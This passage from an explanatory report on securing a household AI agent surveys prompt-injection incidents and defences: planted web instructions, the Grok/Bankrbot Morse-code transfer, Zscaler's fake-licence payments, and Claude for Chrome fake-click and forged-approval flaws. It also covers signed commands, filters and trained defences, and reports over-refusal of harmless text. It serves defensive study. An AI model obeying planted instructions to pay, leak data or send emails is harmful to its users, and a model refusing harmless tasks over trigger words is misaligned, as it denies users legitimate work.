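- compare what the assistant would do with and without the outside material;
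- restrict what the assistant may launch after it has read outside material;
- limit how many tools or agents it may call in a row.

They then estimated that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors (1), a doctorate-level understanding of AI (1), detailed knowledge of the safeguards (0) and months of preparation (0) to get past all five. The attack would still work at any time (3) and rely on a frequent request (2). The mean of these ratings is 1.17, which puts the likelihood at "unlikely". Six risks became medium, including the window, the video and the stolen emails. Four became low and four very low.

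The boundary between unlikely and moderately likely is 1.2, so this result depends on a very small margin. If a single rating were one point higher, perhaps because the attacker could prepare in less than a month, the mean would be 1.33 and all six medium risks would be high again. The same people chose both sets of ratings, and the improvement reflects their confidence in the safeguards. A designer can reasonably use a second scoring like this to decide which defences to build, but would need to attack the finished system to find out whether they work.

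### Planted instructions on live websites

Several teams have searched for planted instructions outside the laboratory. The public web is the easiest place to look because large archives of it already exist. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2–3 billion pages each month. Google's researchers searched for phrases typical of known attacks, then used Gemini to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and finally checked the results by hand. Most of the initial phrase matches were harmless because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases that attackers use.

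Many of the genuine instructions were harmless too. Some were pranks that told an AI reader to change its tone. Some site owners asked for extra context in summaries of their pages, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business or to stay off their site. One site tried to lure agents to a page that would never finish loading. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and those were crude. It also found commands to delete files on a user's computer, but thought these were unlikely to succeed.

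Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. This suggests growing interest, but Google did not publish the number of cases, so the total may still be small.

In the same month, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten live examples that the security company Forcepoint had found. One contained full directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, another a command to delete what appears to be a folder of backups, and a third a request for secret keys. Others read more like jokes. One blog had a hidden paragraph with instructions for AI readers to credit the blog's author and mention cows repeatedly, and another site had a request for a poem about corn.

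Sewani concludes that in every case the agent reads the page and a real action follows. However, his examples show only the instructions people had planted. He does not identify an agent that obeyed any of them or a person who lost anything.

Help Net Security compared the two reports in *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani suspected organised tools because several sites used the same wording, but the larger collection gathered by Khodayari and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. In that collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, and the most common one, which appeared on 373 hosts, was only a request for random numbers. People evidently copy these phrases from one another.

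Their study is also the best guide to how common planted instructions are. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025, about half of that month's Common Crawl archive, for 3,963 typical phrases. Of 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075 as real instructions to a machine. These came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts they covered (about one in 87,000). Site operators had planted about 81% of these instructions on their own sites, often to keep AI systems away, and fewer than 2% were in comments and other contributions from visitors. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording, so the true numbers are probably higher.

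The team then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models were asked to summarise pages that each contained one of the planted instructions. Smaller models followed up to 8% of the instructions when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are much lower than the one in four that Zhan and colleagues measured on an older agent. This is perhaps partly because many of the web instructions were written as pranks or notices, with little effort to defeat a particular model. The trials also tested only summarising, so they don't measure how often an agent with a payment tool would follow an instruction to pay.

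### From planted text to losses

Evidence from 2026 shows more deliberate attempts. In March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page with hidden text meant to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements. In July, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described criminal forums where sellers advertised tools that put hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, web pages and calendar invitations, from about $150 a month. The calendar tool's invitations appear in the victim's calendar even if the victim hasn't accepted them, which is how Nassi and colleagues had reached Gemini. Proofpoint still considered these tools experimental and thought most criminals had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people worked so well.

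Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, also from July, comes closer to a successful attack. The security company found a fake documentation site for programming software. The site's creator had pushed it up the search results, and hidden text on it told coding agents they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and sent it to the site with each of 26 models. The agent made the payment with four of them, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test ran in an isolated environment without real money.

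A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they also had the real site for comparison. Without the real site, two models accepted it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so when given the fake alongside other web pages, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only the fake.

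Zscaler did not confirm that either site had cheated anyone's agent. The cryptocurrency wallet behind the licence scam had received payments, but they were larger than the licence price, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, nevertheless attributes financial losses to the two campaigns, so anyone who counted incidents from that database would count a payment made in a laboratory as a theft.

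The clearest reported loss happened on the social network X in May 2026. Bankrbot is an agent that trades cryptocurrency when people send it instructions in public posts. Its maker, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте*, the attacker published a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it and posted the result, an order for Bankrbot to transfer 3 billion tokens. Bankrbot treated Grok's post as a command from the wallet's owner and sent tokens worth about $200,000 to the attacker. A Bankr developer said 80% of the value had since come back.

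The wallet could make such a transfer because it held a membership token that gave it wider permissions. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* reports that the attacker first sent the token to Grok's wallet. The Insider reports that the attacker found it already there. If the attacker did send it, a stranger changed what the system could do as well as what it read. A list of input channels that left out tokens sent to the wallet would then have missed the step that made the transfer possible.

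Two weeks later, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) puts the loss at $170,000 or more, and Bankr promised to repay it all. The cause is less certain than in the first case. Yu Xian, founder of the security company SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited Bankrbot's trust in Grok, and cited a reply from Bankr's account. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) quotes one victim, Austen Allred, who saw no sign of a login to his account and suspected the attacker had obtained his private keys in some other way. If Allred is right, this was an ordinary theft and isn't evidence about prompt injection.

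Common Crawl leaves out most social media, so neither Google's search nor the one by Khodayari and colleagues could have found the Morse code message. It also contains no private email or calendars, which are the household agent's most exposed channels. The phishing emails that Barracuda reported show that somebody is trying to attack AI assistants by email. The low counts from the web are therefore weak evidence about the owner's inbox, and the owner would do better to rank the routes by how easily an attacker could use them and how much harm they could do. Email and calendar invitations belong at the top of that ranking, even though no confirmed burglary has begun with either.

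The owner will also have to revisit the list from time to time. An earlier version of Bankrbot had a rule against acting on Grok's replies, to prevent this kind of attack. The developers left that rule out when they built a new version and restored it only after the theft.

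## Verifying who sent a command

Bankrbot treated a post from Grok's account as proof that the wallet's owner wanted a transfer. A system can avoid this kind of mistake by checking who sent a command, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether it is new or a recording of an old one, and whether the sender is allowed to have the action carried out. A system can get one of these checks right and still fail on another. DJI's servers correctly identified Azdoufal but gave him access to other people's vacuums. If the Dallas intruder replayed a recording, the signal was genuine and unaltered but old.

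### A signed command to the window

Suppose the household's windows have small networked motors, and the owner's phone shares a secret key with all of them. The key is a long random number that nobody else has. At two in the afternoon the owner taps a button to open the bedroom window. The phone writes a message with four parts: the identity of the device (bedroom window), a counter that goes up with every command (418), an expiry time (14:01) and the command itself (open). It then computes a tag:

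$$t=\mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{device},\ \text{counter},\ \text{expiry},\ \text{command})$$

MAC stands for message authentication code, a published function that combines the key $k$ with the four parts to produce a short string of digits, called a tag. Changing any part gives a completely different tag. Nobody knows a practical way to compute the right tag without the key, and a random guess at a 128-bit tag has one chance in $2^{128}$ (about $3.4\times10^{38}$) of being right. An ordinary checksum would not work because it uses no key, so anyone who changed the message could also compute the new checksum.

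The phone sends the four parts and the tag, and the motor goes through five steps:

1. It recomputes the tag from the parts it received and its own copy of the key, and rejects the message if the two tags differ.
2. It checks that the message names the bedroom window.
3. It checks that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted from this phone.
4. It checks that the expiry time has not passed.
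5. It looks up whether this phone may open this window.

If the message passes every step, the motor saves the new counter and opens the window. Each step stops something different.

| What someone tries | What stops it |
|---|---|
| A stranger writes an "open" message of his own | Step 1, because he has no key |
| He intercepts a "close" message and changes it to "open" | Step 1, because the tag belongs to the old text |
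| He sends the bedroom's message to the kitchen window | Step 2 |
| He records the message and sends it again 20 seconds later | Step 3, because the motor has already accepted 418 |
| He blocks the message and delivers it himself at midnight | Step 4 |
| A guest's phone, with a valid key of its own, sends "open" | Step 5, if guests may not open windows |

Commands need both a counter and an expiry time. The motor never received the blocked message, so the counter value 418 still looks new when the message is delivered at midnight, and the expiry time is needed to reject it. With an expiry time alone, a recorded command would still work if it were replayed within a minute.

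Small mistakes can undo these protections. If the motor saved the counter before checking the tag, a stranger could send a message with an invalid tag and a very high counter, and the motor would then refuse every genuine command. The motor also has to keep the counter through a power cut. Its clock has to be right, so it should not accept the time from unverified devices on the network. A tag does not hide the message, so someone listening can learn that the window is open unless the phone also encrypts what it sends. Someone who jams the radio can still stop the owner from closing the window.

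### Shared keys, public keys and stolen keys

With a shared key, any device that can check a tag can also forge one. A burglar who unscrewed the motor from the shed window and read the key out of its memory could open every window in the house. A separate key for each window would limit the damage to the shed. Unitree's robots had an extreme form of the shared-key problem because every unit's firmware contained the same keys.

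Public-key signatures also avoid the problem. The phone creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the windows. Signing a command requires the private key, but checking the signature requires only the public key, so the burglar would learn nothing useful from the shed. A signature is also better evidence in a dispute, because with a shared key nobody can prove from the record alone whether the phone or the motor produced a tag.

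Public keys require more computation and longer messages than shared secrets, which can matter for a small battery-powered sensor. The windows must also check that a public key belongs to the owner's phone, because an attacker who could register his own key would not need to steal one. The case for public keys is stronger for software agents. The proposal *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) advises against shared secrets for agents because automated systems are more likely to leak them.

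With either kind of key, a thief who has the signing key can write a new message with the next counter and a later expiry time, and it will pass every verification step. Many phones can keep the private key in a chip that signs messages without releasing the key. This prevents copying, but a thief who can unlock the phone can still use the key to sign messages.

The owner then has to revoke the key by removing it from the list on every window. A window that is offline will not receive the update and will keep accepting commands from the stolen phone. Designers therefore often use credentials that expire after a short time, perhaps a day, so that a missed revocation matters only until then. The household then depends on the server that issues new credentials each morning, and if it fails, the owner may be unable to open his windows from his phone.

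### Default passwords and the law

Someone must be able to add a new phone to the list, and in many homes a password protects that step. If that password is a factory default that a stranger can look up, the stranger can register their own phone and sign valid commands.

In the UK, manufacturers may no longer sell consumer devices that work this way. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), which came into force on 29 April 2024, requires each password to be unique to the product or defined by the user. The regulations also ban unique passwords that are easy to guess, including those that differ by only a few characters from one unit to the next. A manufacturer that breaks the law can face a penalty of £10 million, according to the IoT Security Foundation's *UK PSTI Executive Brief* (2024).

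The rule applies once a product has left its factory default state. *The teeth of the UK’s IoT security legislation*, a commentary on the draft, notes that a manufacturer may still use a default password to start up a new device, as long as it leads only to a step where someone sets a unique one. The commentary calls this less than ideal but practical for people who install many devices.

The regulations draw partly on ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The standard has nearly the same rule. Outside the factory default state, every password must be unique to the device or defined by the user, and manufacturers must generate unique passwords in a way that reduces the risk of automated attacks on a whole type of device. Unlike the binding UK regulations, the standard is voluntary on its own.

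The law bans the kind of factory passwords that Mirai exploited. It also requires manufacturers to tell customers how to report security problems, state how long they will provide updates, and supply a statement of compliance. A manufacturer could meet these requirements and still sell a window motor that accepts replayed commands.

### Agents acting for people

The household agent also sends commands to businesses outside the house. The easiest way to set this up is to give it the owner's passwords. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that agents now often impersonate their users without outside services being able to tell. If the agent cancels a flight by mistake, the airline's records show that the owner cancelled it.

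An app that asks to see someone's calendar usually relies on OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets people grant a program limited access without handing over a password. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth fits agents badly because it assumes that a person is there to consent and that permission passes only once, from one program to one service. An agent may act while its user is asleep and hand part of the job to another agent. Developers who use OAuth unchanged end up letting the agent reuse the user's token or giving it a broad key that never changes, and either way they lose the record of who did what.

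*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth and a related protocol, OpenID Connect, for this purpose. The user issues a signed credential that identifies the agent and states what it may do. A service that receives the credential can check whether it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person has allowed the action. Because the credential names both the person and the agent, the airline's records would show that the agent had cancelled the flight on the owner's behalf.

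South and colleagues' main example is an agent that books a holiday. The user could paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to stay within a budget, but the budget would then hold only if the model followed that instruction. They would rather authorise the agent to buy from particular booking services, which store the card securely and enforce a spending limit themselves. A planted instruction might still make the agent try to overspend, but the purchase would fail.

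A credential can also record what an agent is unable to do. In another of their examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal assumes the agent can use everything there. The agent handles only text, so it ignores a specialist's video and gives an incomplete diagnosis, with a caveat that the doctor overlooks. If the credential had stated this limitation, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video. Password checks alone would not have prevented the error, since nobody involved was malicious and the agent's login was valid.

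Agents that hire other agents need a chain of these credentials. Suppose the owner allows the household agent to see his calendar and spend up to £200 on repairs until Friday. The agent could give a plumber's booking agent permission to see the free hours on Wednesday, and nothing more. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* requires that nobody pass on more than they hold, so the permissions $P$ can only shrink along the chain:

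$$P_{\text{owner}}\supseteq P_{\text{household agent}}\supseteq P_{\text{booking agent}}$$

Whoever receives the last credential has to check the whole chain, since one forged link could introduce a permission that the owner never gave. The proposal also recommends expiry dates and calls for a reliable way to revoke a link.

Some designs keep credentials away from the agent. *AI Identity* describes a vault that holds them and gives the agent only a reference to use when it needs a credential. If an email tricked the agent into revealing everything it had read, the agent would expose the reference but not the password. A hijacked agent could still ask the vault to use the credential, so its permissions have to be narrow as well.

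Adoption seems to be at an early stage. In January 2025, South and colleagues found limited OAuth support in some agent tools, such as OpenAI's GPT Actions. OIDC-A is still a proposal, despite its version number. According to *AI Identity*, there is no standard format for a delegation chain, and both a project at the US standards agency NIST and industry guidance treat this as an obstacle to adoption by businesses. A household can therefore get narrow permissions from individual services that offer them, but probably not a delegation chain that every service could read.

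### Signed payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed records called mandates to show what a user has allowed an agent to buy. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate authorises the payment. Each has an open form, which sets limits before anyone has chosen an item, and a closed form for the final purchase. An earlier version of AP2 used the names "intent mandate" and "cart mandate", which still appear in press reports.

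For example, the owner wants a new motor for the shed window, so he signs an open mandate to buy one motor of a certain type for no more than £120 before Friday. The agent finds one for £104, and the closed mandate records that motor at that price. If a planted instruction had led the agent to put a £600 phone in the basket, the closed mandate would not match the open one, and a merchant or payment provider that checked them would refuse the sale. If someone changed the price after signing, the signature would no longer be valid.

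How well a mandate protects a user depends on how narrow its limits are. A mandate for a window motor would have ruled out the $3 licence that Zscaler's test agents paid for, but a mandate for any software a project might need, up to $50, would have allowed it. Some users will sign loose mandates like the second because they save trouble.

Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards, argues that payment firms need a common standard to avoid incompatible systems. Google said that more than 60 firms supported AP2 at its launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. A firm can support the protocol long before its customers buy anything through it, so this figure doesn't show how much AP2 is used.

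### The click that nobody made

All these schemes assume that the first instruction came from the user. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension from the AI company Anthropic, is an example of a product getting this wrong. It lets Anthropic's Claude model read and operate web pages using accounts the user is already signed in to.

In April 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported that the extension accepted instructions from any script running on the claude.ai website. The extension checked which site a message came from but not which program had sent it. Other browser extensions can run scripts on that site too, so a malicious one could give Claude orders. In LayerX's tests, Claude shared a private file with an outsider and sent emails on an attacker's behalf.

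Anthropic responded in May by adding approval steps and limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks. This was an improvement because another extension could no longer write its own instructions. But according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the change did not affect who could make the requests.

Manifold Security, another security company, then found that a script could still start any of the nine tasks with a fake click (The Hacker News, 2026). The extension responded to clicks on a certain button without checking a flag that the browser sets to distinguish a person's click from a script's. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

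In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. Manifold researcher Ax Sharma believed one extra line of code would fix it, according to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*.

Manifold also found that a setting in the web address of Claude's side panel could switch off permission checks. Only Anthropic's own extension could create that address, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to exploit the setting.

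Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and later closed both reports. It said that an earlier report, still open "pending a complete fix", already covered the underlying cause of the fake click. It treated the address setting as informational because only its own software used it. In July, Manifold found the same code in version 1.0.80, eight releases later, and The Hacker News confirmed this by examining that version. By 14 July, Anthropic had not issued a patch or replied publicly.

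The extension became generally available on 26 August, according to @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？*. Claude can now approve its own actions after a classifier compares each one with the user's original request. This helps against text planted on a web page, but it might not catch a fake click, because the fake click supplies the request that the classifier checks actions against.

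Manifold's attack is closer to a forged command than to indirect prompt injection, which is how Manifold classes it. Anthropic wrote the text of all nine tasks, and the model did nothing wrong in following them. The distinction affects the remedy because software can check a click reliably, but nobody has an equally reliable check for planted text.

Approvals can also be forged. LayerX found that Claude would eventually accept a repeated "yes" even when it had asked for a more specific answer. In November, The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) described a similar weakness in Dispatch, a feature that sends tasks to Claude on the user's computer. The approval buttons appeared in a web page that a malicious extension could control, so the extension could press them. Researchers at Forever Security used this weakness to install a software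 package that opened the calculator. Claude at first treated the package as suspicious, but went ahead after another message that seemed to come from the user.

The researchers reported no real attacks. They said Anthropic accepted their report as valid but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it already knew about, and told them in October that it would retire Dispatch. Existing users could still use Dispatch in early November.

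LayerX recommends tying each approval to one specific action and making it valid only once. The tag on the window command works similarly, since it covers the word "open" and the number 418 together. The owner's approval should also come from a device that the attacker does not control, because otherwise the attacker can approve the action they want.

### The confused deputy

LayerX called the extension a confused deputy, the same term David C uses for language models. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, alongside the system's billing records. A user asked it to write its debugging output to the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it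 overwrote the billing records.

The system identified the compiler as the program writing to the file and confirmed that it had permission, but did not check on whose behalf it was writing. A programmer can fix this by making the compiler use the user's permissions for any file the user names.

Doing the same for the household agent is much harder. Suppose a stranger's email causes it to open the bedroom window. The agent writes the command, adds the next counter and a proper expiry time, and signs the message with its own private key. The message has a valid signature, names the right device, includes a new counter and comes from a sender with permission to open windows. The motor's checks all work as intended, and the window opens. Ideally the command would carry the stranger's permissions, and the stranger has none. But the model has read the email along with the owner's request and cannot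 reliably identify which of them led to the command.

Verification still limits what the stranger can achieve. If the agent's credential lets it open windows only while someone is at home, step 5 rejects the command when the house is empty, however persuasive the email was. The agent should therefore have its own key, because the motor could not apply a stricter rule to the agent if it signed with the owner's key. Separate keys also let the owner check afterwards whether the agent or his phone opened the window, though they don't protect him from his own mistakes.

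A signature also does not make a statement true. A criminal who takes over the gas company's email account can send a false leak warning with the company's valid signature. A thermometer with its own key will sign whatever temperature it measures, even if someone is holding a lighter under it.

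## Filtering inputs and training models to ignore planted instructions

Verifying the sender doesn't make a stranger's email safe, and the household agent has to read it anyway. Software can reject or clean the text before the model sees it, flag it as a likely attack, or label it as coming from a stranger. The model's developer can also train the model to ignore planted instructions. All of these measures let some attacks through, and most also prevent the agent from doing some useful work for its owner.

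### Fixed formats

Inputs are safest when their format can't hold an instruction. When an indoor thermometer reports to a household agent, the software can accept a number between −30 and 60 and reject everything else. A plumber's booking form can offer a list of dates and times instead of a message box. Ordinary code checks these values against fixed rules, so rewording an attack doesn't help an attacker get past them.

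A fixed format excludes any information that doesn't fit it. A plumber can pick Wednesday at two from a list, but he can't explain that someone needs to turn the water off first. Designers therefore tend to add a free-text field for notes, which can carry planted instructions. Blue41 put its instruction in such a field when it used a €0.02 transfer against Bunq's assistant. A fixed format also accepts false values in the right form, such as a reading from a thermometer that someone is heating with a lighter.

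### Removing hidden text

Emails and web pages don't fit into a form, but software can remove the parts that a human reader wouldn't see. It works out how the page would look on a screen, then deletes code comments, text in the same colour as the background and zero-width characters, and passes on the rest. This would have removed about 70% of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected.

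The program has to delete the hidden words as well as the markup around them. If it removes only the markup, a hidden comment looks like an ordinary sentence. That may be why the smaller models in Khodayari and colleagues' trials followed more of the planted instructions in plain text than in pages that kept their structure.

Filtering out hidden material also removes useful content, such as descriptions of images and the addresses behind links. Attackers can also put instructions in visible text, which this filter doesn't remove. The calendar title that made Gemini open a window was visible, and so was the Morse code used to empty Grok's wallet. A self-driving vehicle can't discard visible text, because it has to read road signs.

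A more ambitious cleaner, DataFilter, uses a language model. It receives the user's request along with the outside text, and removes planted instructions while trying to keep the information. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) compared DataFilter with a new cleaner that also receives a description of the agent's purpose, tools and limits. The description raised the rate of successful protection from 78% to 85%. It helps because a security agent may have good reason to work with attack text that a travel agent has no use for. Both cleaners use a model that reads the outside text, so an attacker can try to manipulate the cleaner too.

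### Classifiers and rare attacks

A classifier gives a piece of text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how much it resembles an attack. Developers train it on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software drops the text or stops and asks a person. Classifiers are popular because many are small and need little computing power, and because an owner can add one without changing the agent.

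Attacks are rare, however, and this makes even an accurate classifier hard to live with. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 messages are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches about 9.5 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{p\,c}{p\,c+(1-p)\,f}=\frac{0.0001\times0.95}{0.0001\times0.95+0.9999\times0.01}\approx0.0094$$

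where $p$ is the share of messages that are malicious, $c$ the share of attacks the filter catches, and $f$ its false-positive rate. Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. A household that received 50 messages a day would take about five and a half years to reach 100,000, and the owner would get a false alarm every other day. He would probably stop reading the alerts long before a real one came.

A better detection rate hardly helps, since catching every attack would add only half an attack, on average, to the number caught. For half of the alerts to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless messages. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work that also concludes that a very low false-positive rate is a primary requirement because attacks are rare.

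Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of these messages correctly. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a similar problem in a public collection of attacks on an email assistant. Fewer than 1% of the attempts succeeded completely, so a program that always predicted failure would be more than 99% accurate.

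Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The figures below are invented, but real filters follow the same pattern.

| Threshold | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 9.9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Low | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
| Very high | 4 | 10 | 29% |

The best threshold depends on what happens to flagged messages. If a flag only stops the agent from using the door lock until the owner has looked at the message, a low threshold may be tolerable. If the software deletes flagged messages, losing 1,000 of them could easily harm the household more than the few extra attacks that a higher threshold would miss.

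### Filters that block harmless text

Some real filters have false-positive rates far above 1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 filters on the kind of text that agents read, such as lists of records and confirmations from tools. Liu collected the text by running the correct tool calls for each task in two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker present, and recording what the tools returned. All of this text was harmless, so every alert was a false positive.

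A filter called PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's 339 outputs. It gave the message "Password updated." a score of 1.00. Because a task usually involves several outputs, PIGuard flagged at least one output in 59.8% of tasks. ProtectAI's second filter flagged a similar share of AgentDojo's outputs, 30.1%, but only 1.2% of ordinary business emails, so testing it on email alone would not have revealed the higher rate.

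Other filters raised far fewer false alarms. One from Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 outputs, and the two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 each flagged at most 0.6%. But 339 outputs are too few to show that a filter's false-positive rate is low enough for a household. A filter that wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless outputs would make no errors on a test of that size about one time in 20. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms.

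Liu also set each filter's threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate and measured how many attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, an older benchmark, but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs' filter caught 82.2% in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench, but only 37.7% in BIPIA. The attacks were fixed, and Liu expects an attacker who targeted a particular filter to do better.

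Training data explains much of the difference. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short standalone prompts. When those attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected them no more often than those missing from its training data (52.1% against 55.8%). Owners choosing a filter should therefore test it on the output of their own agent's tools.

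Liu may overstate how much work false alarms prevent, because the study counts a task as blocked if the filter flags any part of it. In *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent with PIGuard completed 63.9% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, against 61.9% with no filter. Some false alarms don't stop a task, since an agent that never sees "Password updated." has still updated the password. This may not explain the whole difference between the two studies.

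In those tests, PIGuard cut the average success rate of five attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%. But when an attack was present, it also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed from 44.5% to 33.8%, because the filter discards the entire output, including the information the user wanted. Someone who can add a comment to a plumber's web page could use this to stop the agent from reading the plumber's opening hours.

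Many false alarms seem to come from particular words. The NotInject test set contains harmless prompts with words common in attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite filter wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), a single trigger word in harmless text raised refusals by 40–50%, while a comparable neutral word did not. A harmless message such as "ignore my last message, I'll come at three" could easily set off a filter like this.

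### Marking a stranger's text

Marking keeps the outside text and shows the model where it begins and ends. The simplest version puts labels before and after each email. Spotlighting can also insert a special character throughout the text or encode the text, so that all of it looks different from the owner's request. Sandwiching repeats the owner's request after the outside text. These methods need no training and usually add only a few tokens.

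The labels guide the model without forcing it to do anything, and an attacker can imitate them by writing a false closing label in the middle of an email and continuing as if the owner were speaking. Tests by He and colleagues applied marking to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Spotlighting lowered the average success rate of the five attacks from 33.3% to 29.1%, and sandwiching lowered it to 17.1%. Spotlighting made almost no difference to ChatInject, an attack that imitates the labels chat software uses to separate speakers. Unpredictable labels are harder to imitate, so Copty and colleagues describe a method that varies both the labels and the arrangement of the prompt.

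### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers can also train the model to treat instructions differently depending on their source. For example, the owner might ask the agent to summarize an email that contains an instruction to unlock the door.

- **Instruction hierarchy:** the developer ranks the sources of instructions, with the developer's own at the top, then the user's, then text from tools. Training examples contain conflicts between them, and the model learns to follow the higher source. It should summarise the email because the request came from the user.
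- **StruQ:** a program in front of the model puts the request and the email in separate sections with reserved markers, and removes any copies of those markers from the email. The developer then trains the model on examples with planted instructions in the data section, where the correct response ignores them.
- **SecAlign:** the developer gives the model two responses to the same input, one that summarises the email and one that unlocks the door. Training makes the summary more likely relative to the other response.

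Training a model to ignore planted instructions adds no charge for the owner each time the agent reads an email, but a household using a commercial product can't do the training itself. The trained model also only tends to ignore such instructions, since it still processes the request and the email together. OpenAI trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B with an instruction hierarchy, but the fixed attacks in He and colleagues' AgentDojo tests still succeeded 47.3% of the time on average.

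Meta-SecAlign, a version of SecAlign for agents, did far better on a small Llama model, cutting the success rate of the same attacks from 13.5% to 0.8%. But it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the model completed from 40.2% to 29.9%.

Like filters, trained models can reject harmless text just because it contains suspicious words. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested them on a small sample of 61 harmless texts that contained words such as "ignore" and "override". A model trained with StruQ refused about 70%, including documentation on how to ignore differences in spacing between two files. Models trained with SecAlign refused 3.3–6.7% of the general texts but 45–65% of those about security.

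*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* also found that trained models often refused the second of two harmless tasks only because it came second, in some cases up to 90% of the time, although they could do the same task on its own. An owner who asked for a summary of the mail and then for the heating to be turned down might get only the summary.

### The defences compared in INFUSE

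*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these defences on agents that work by typing computer commands. The researchers gave the agents 40 realistic jobs, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, each in an isolated environment. They hid 56 planted instructions in files, settings, program output and other places an agent would look while working. One was to upload a private security key. A language model judged whether each attack had worked, and automatic checks looked for traces such as altered files.

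With no defence, the attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs across 19 models, according to the judge. More capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded in 26.3% of runs, and it completed the user's job in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the user would often have had little reason to suspect anything.

The researchers compared the defences on five smaller or cheaper models, with 20 attacks and up to ten of the most vulnerable jobs. Without defences, the attack success rate in this harder test was 58.2%.

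| Defence | What it did | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Firm instructions | Put the user's request in brackets, told the model to follow nothing else, and repeated this after everything it read | 14.3% |
| Marking | Put labels around everything the agent read, with a short warning | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | Had a model rewrite the text as neutral facts | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | Classifier | 43.8% |
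| Llama Guard | Classifier | 44.0% |

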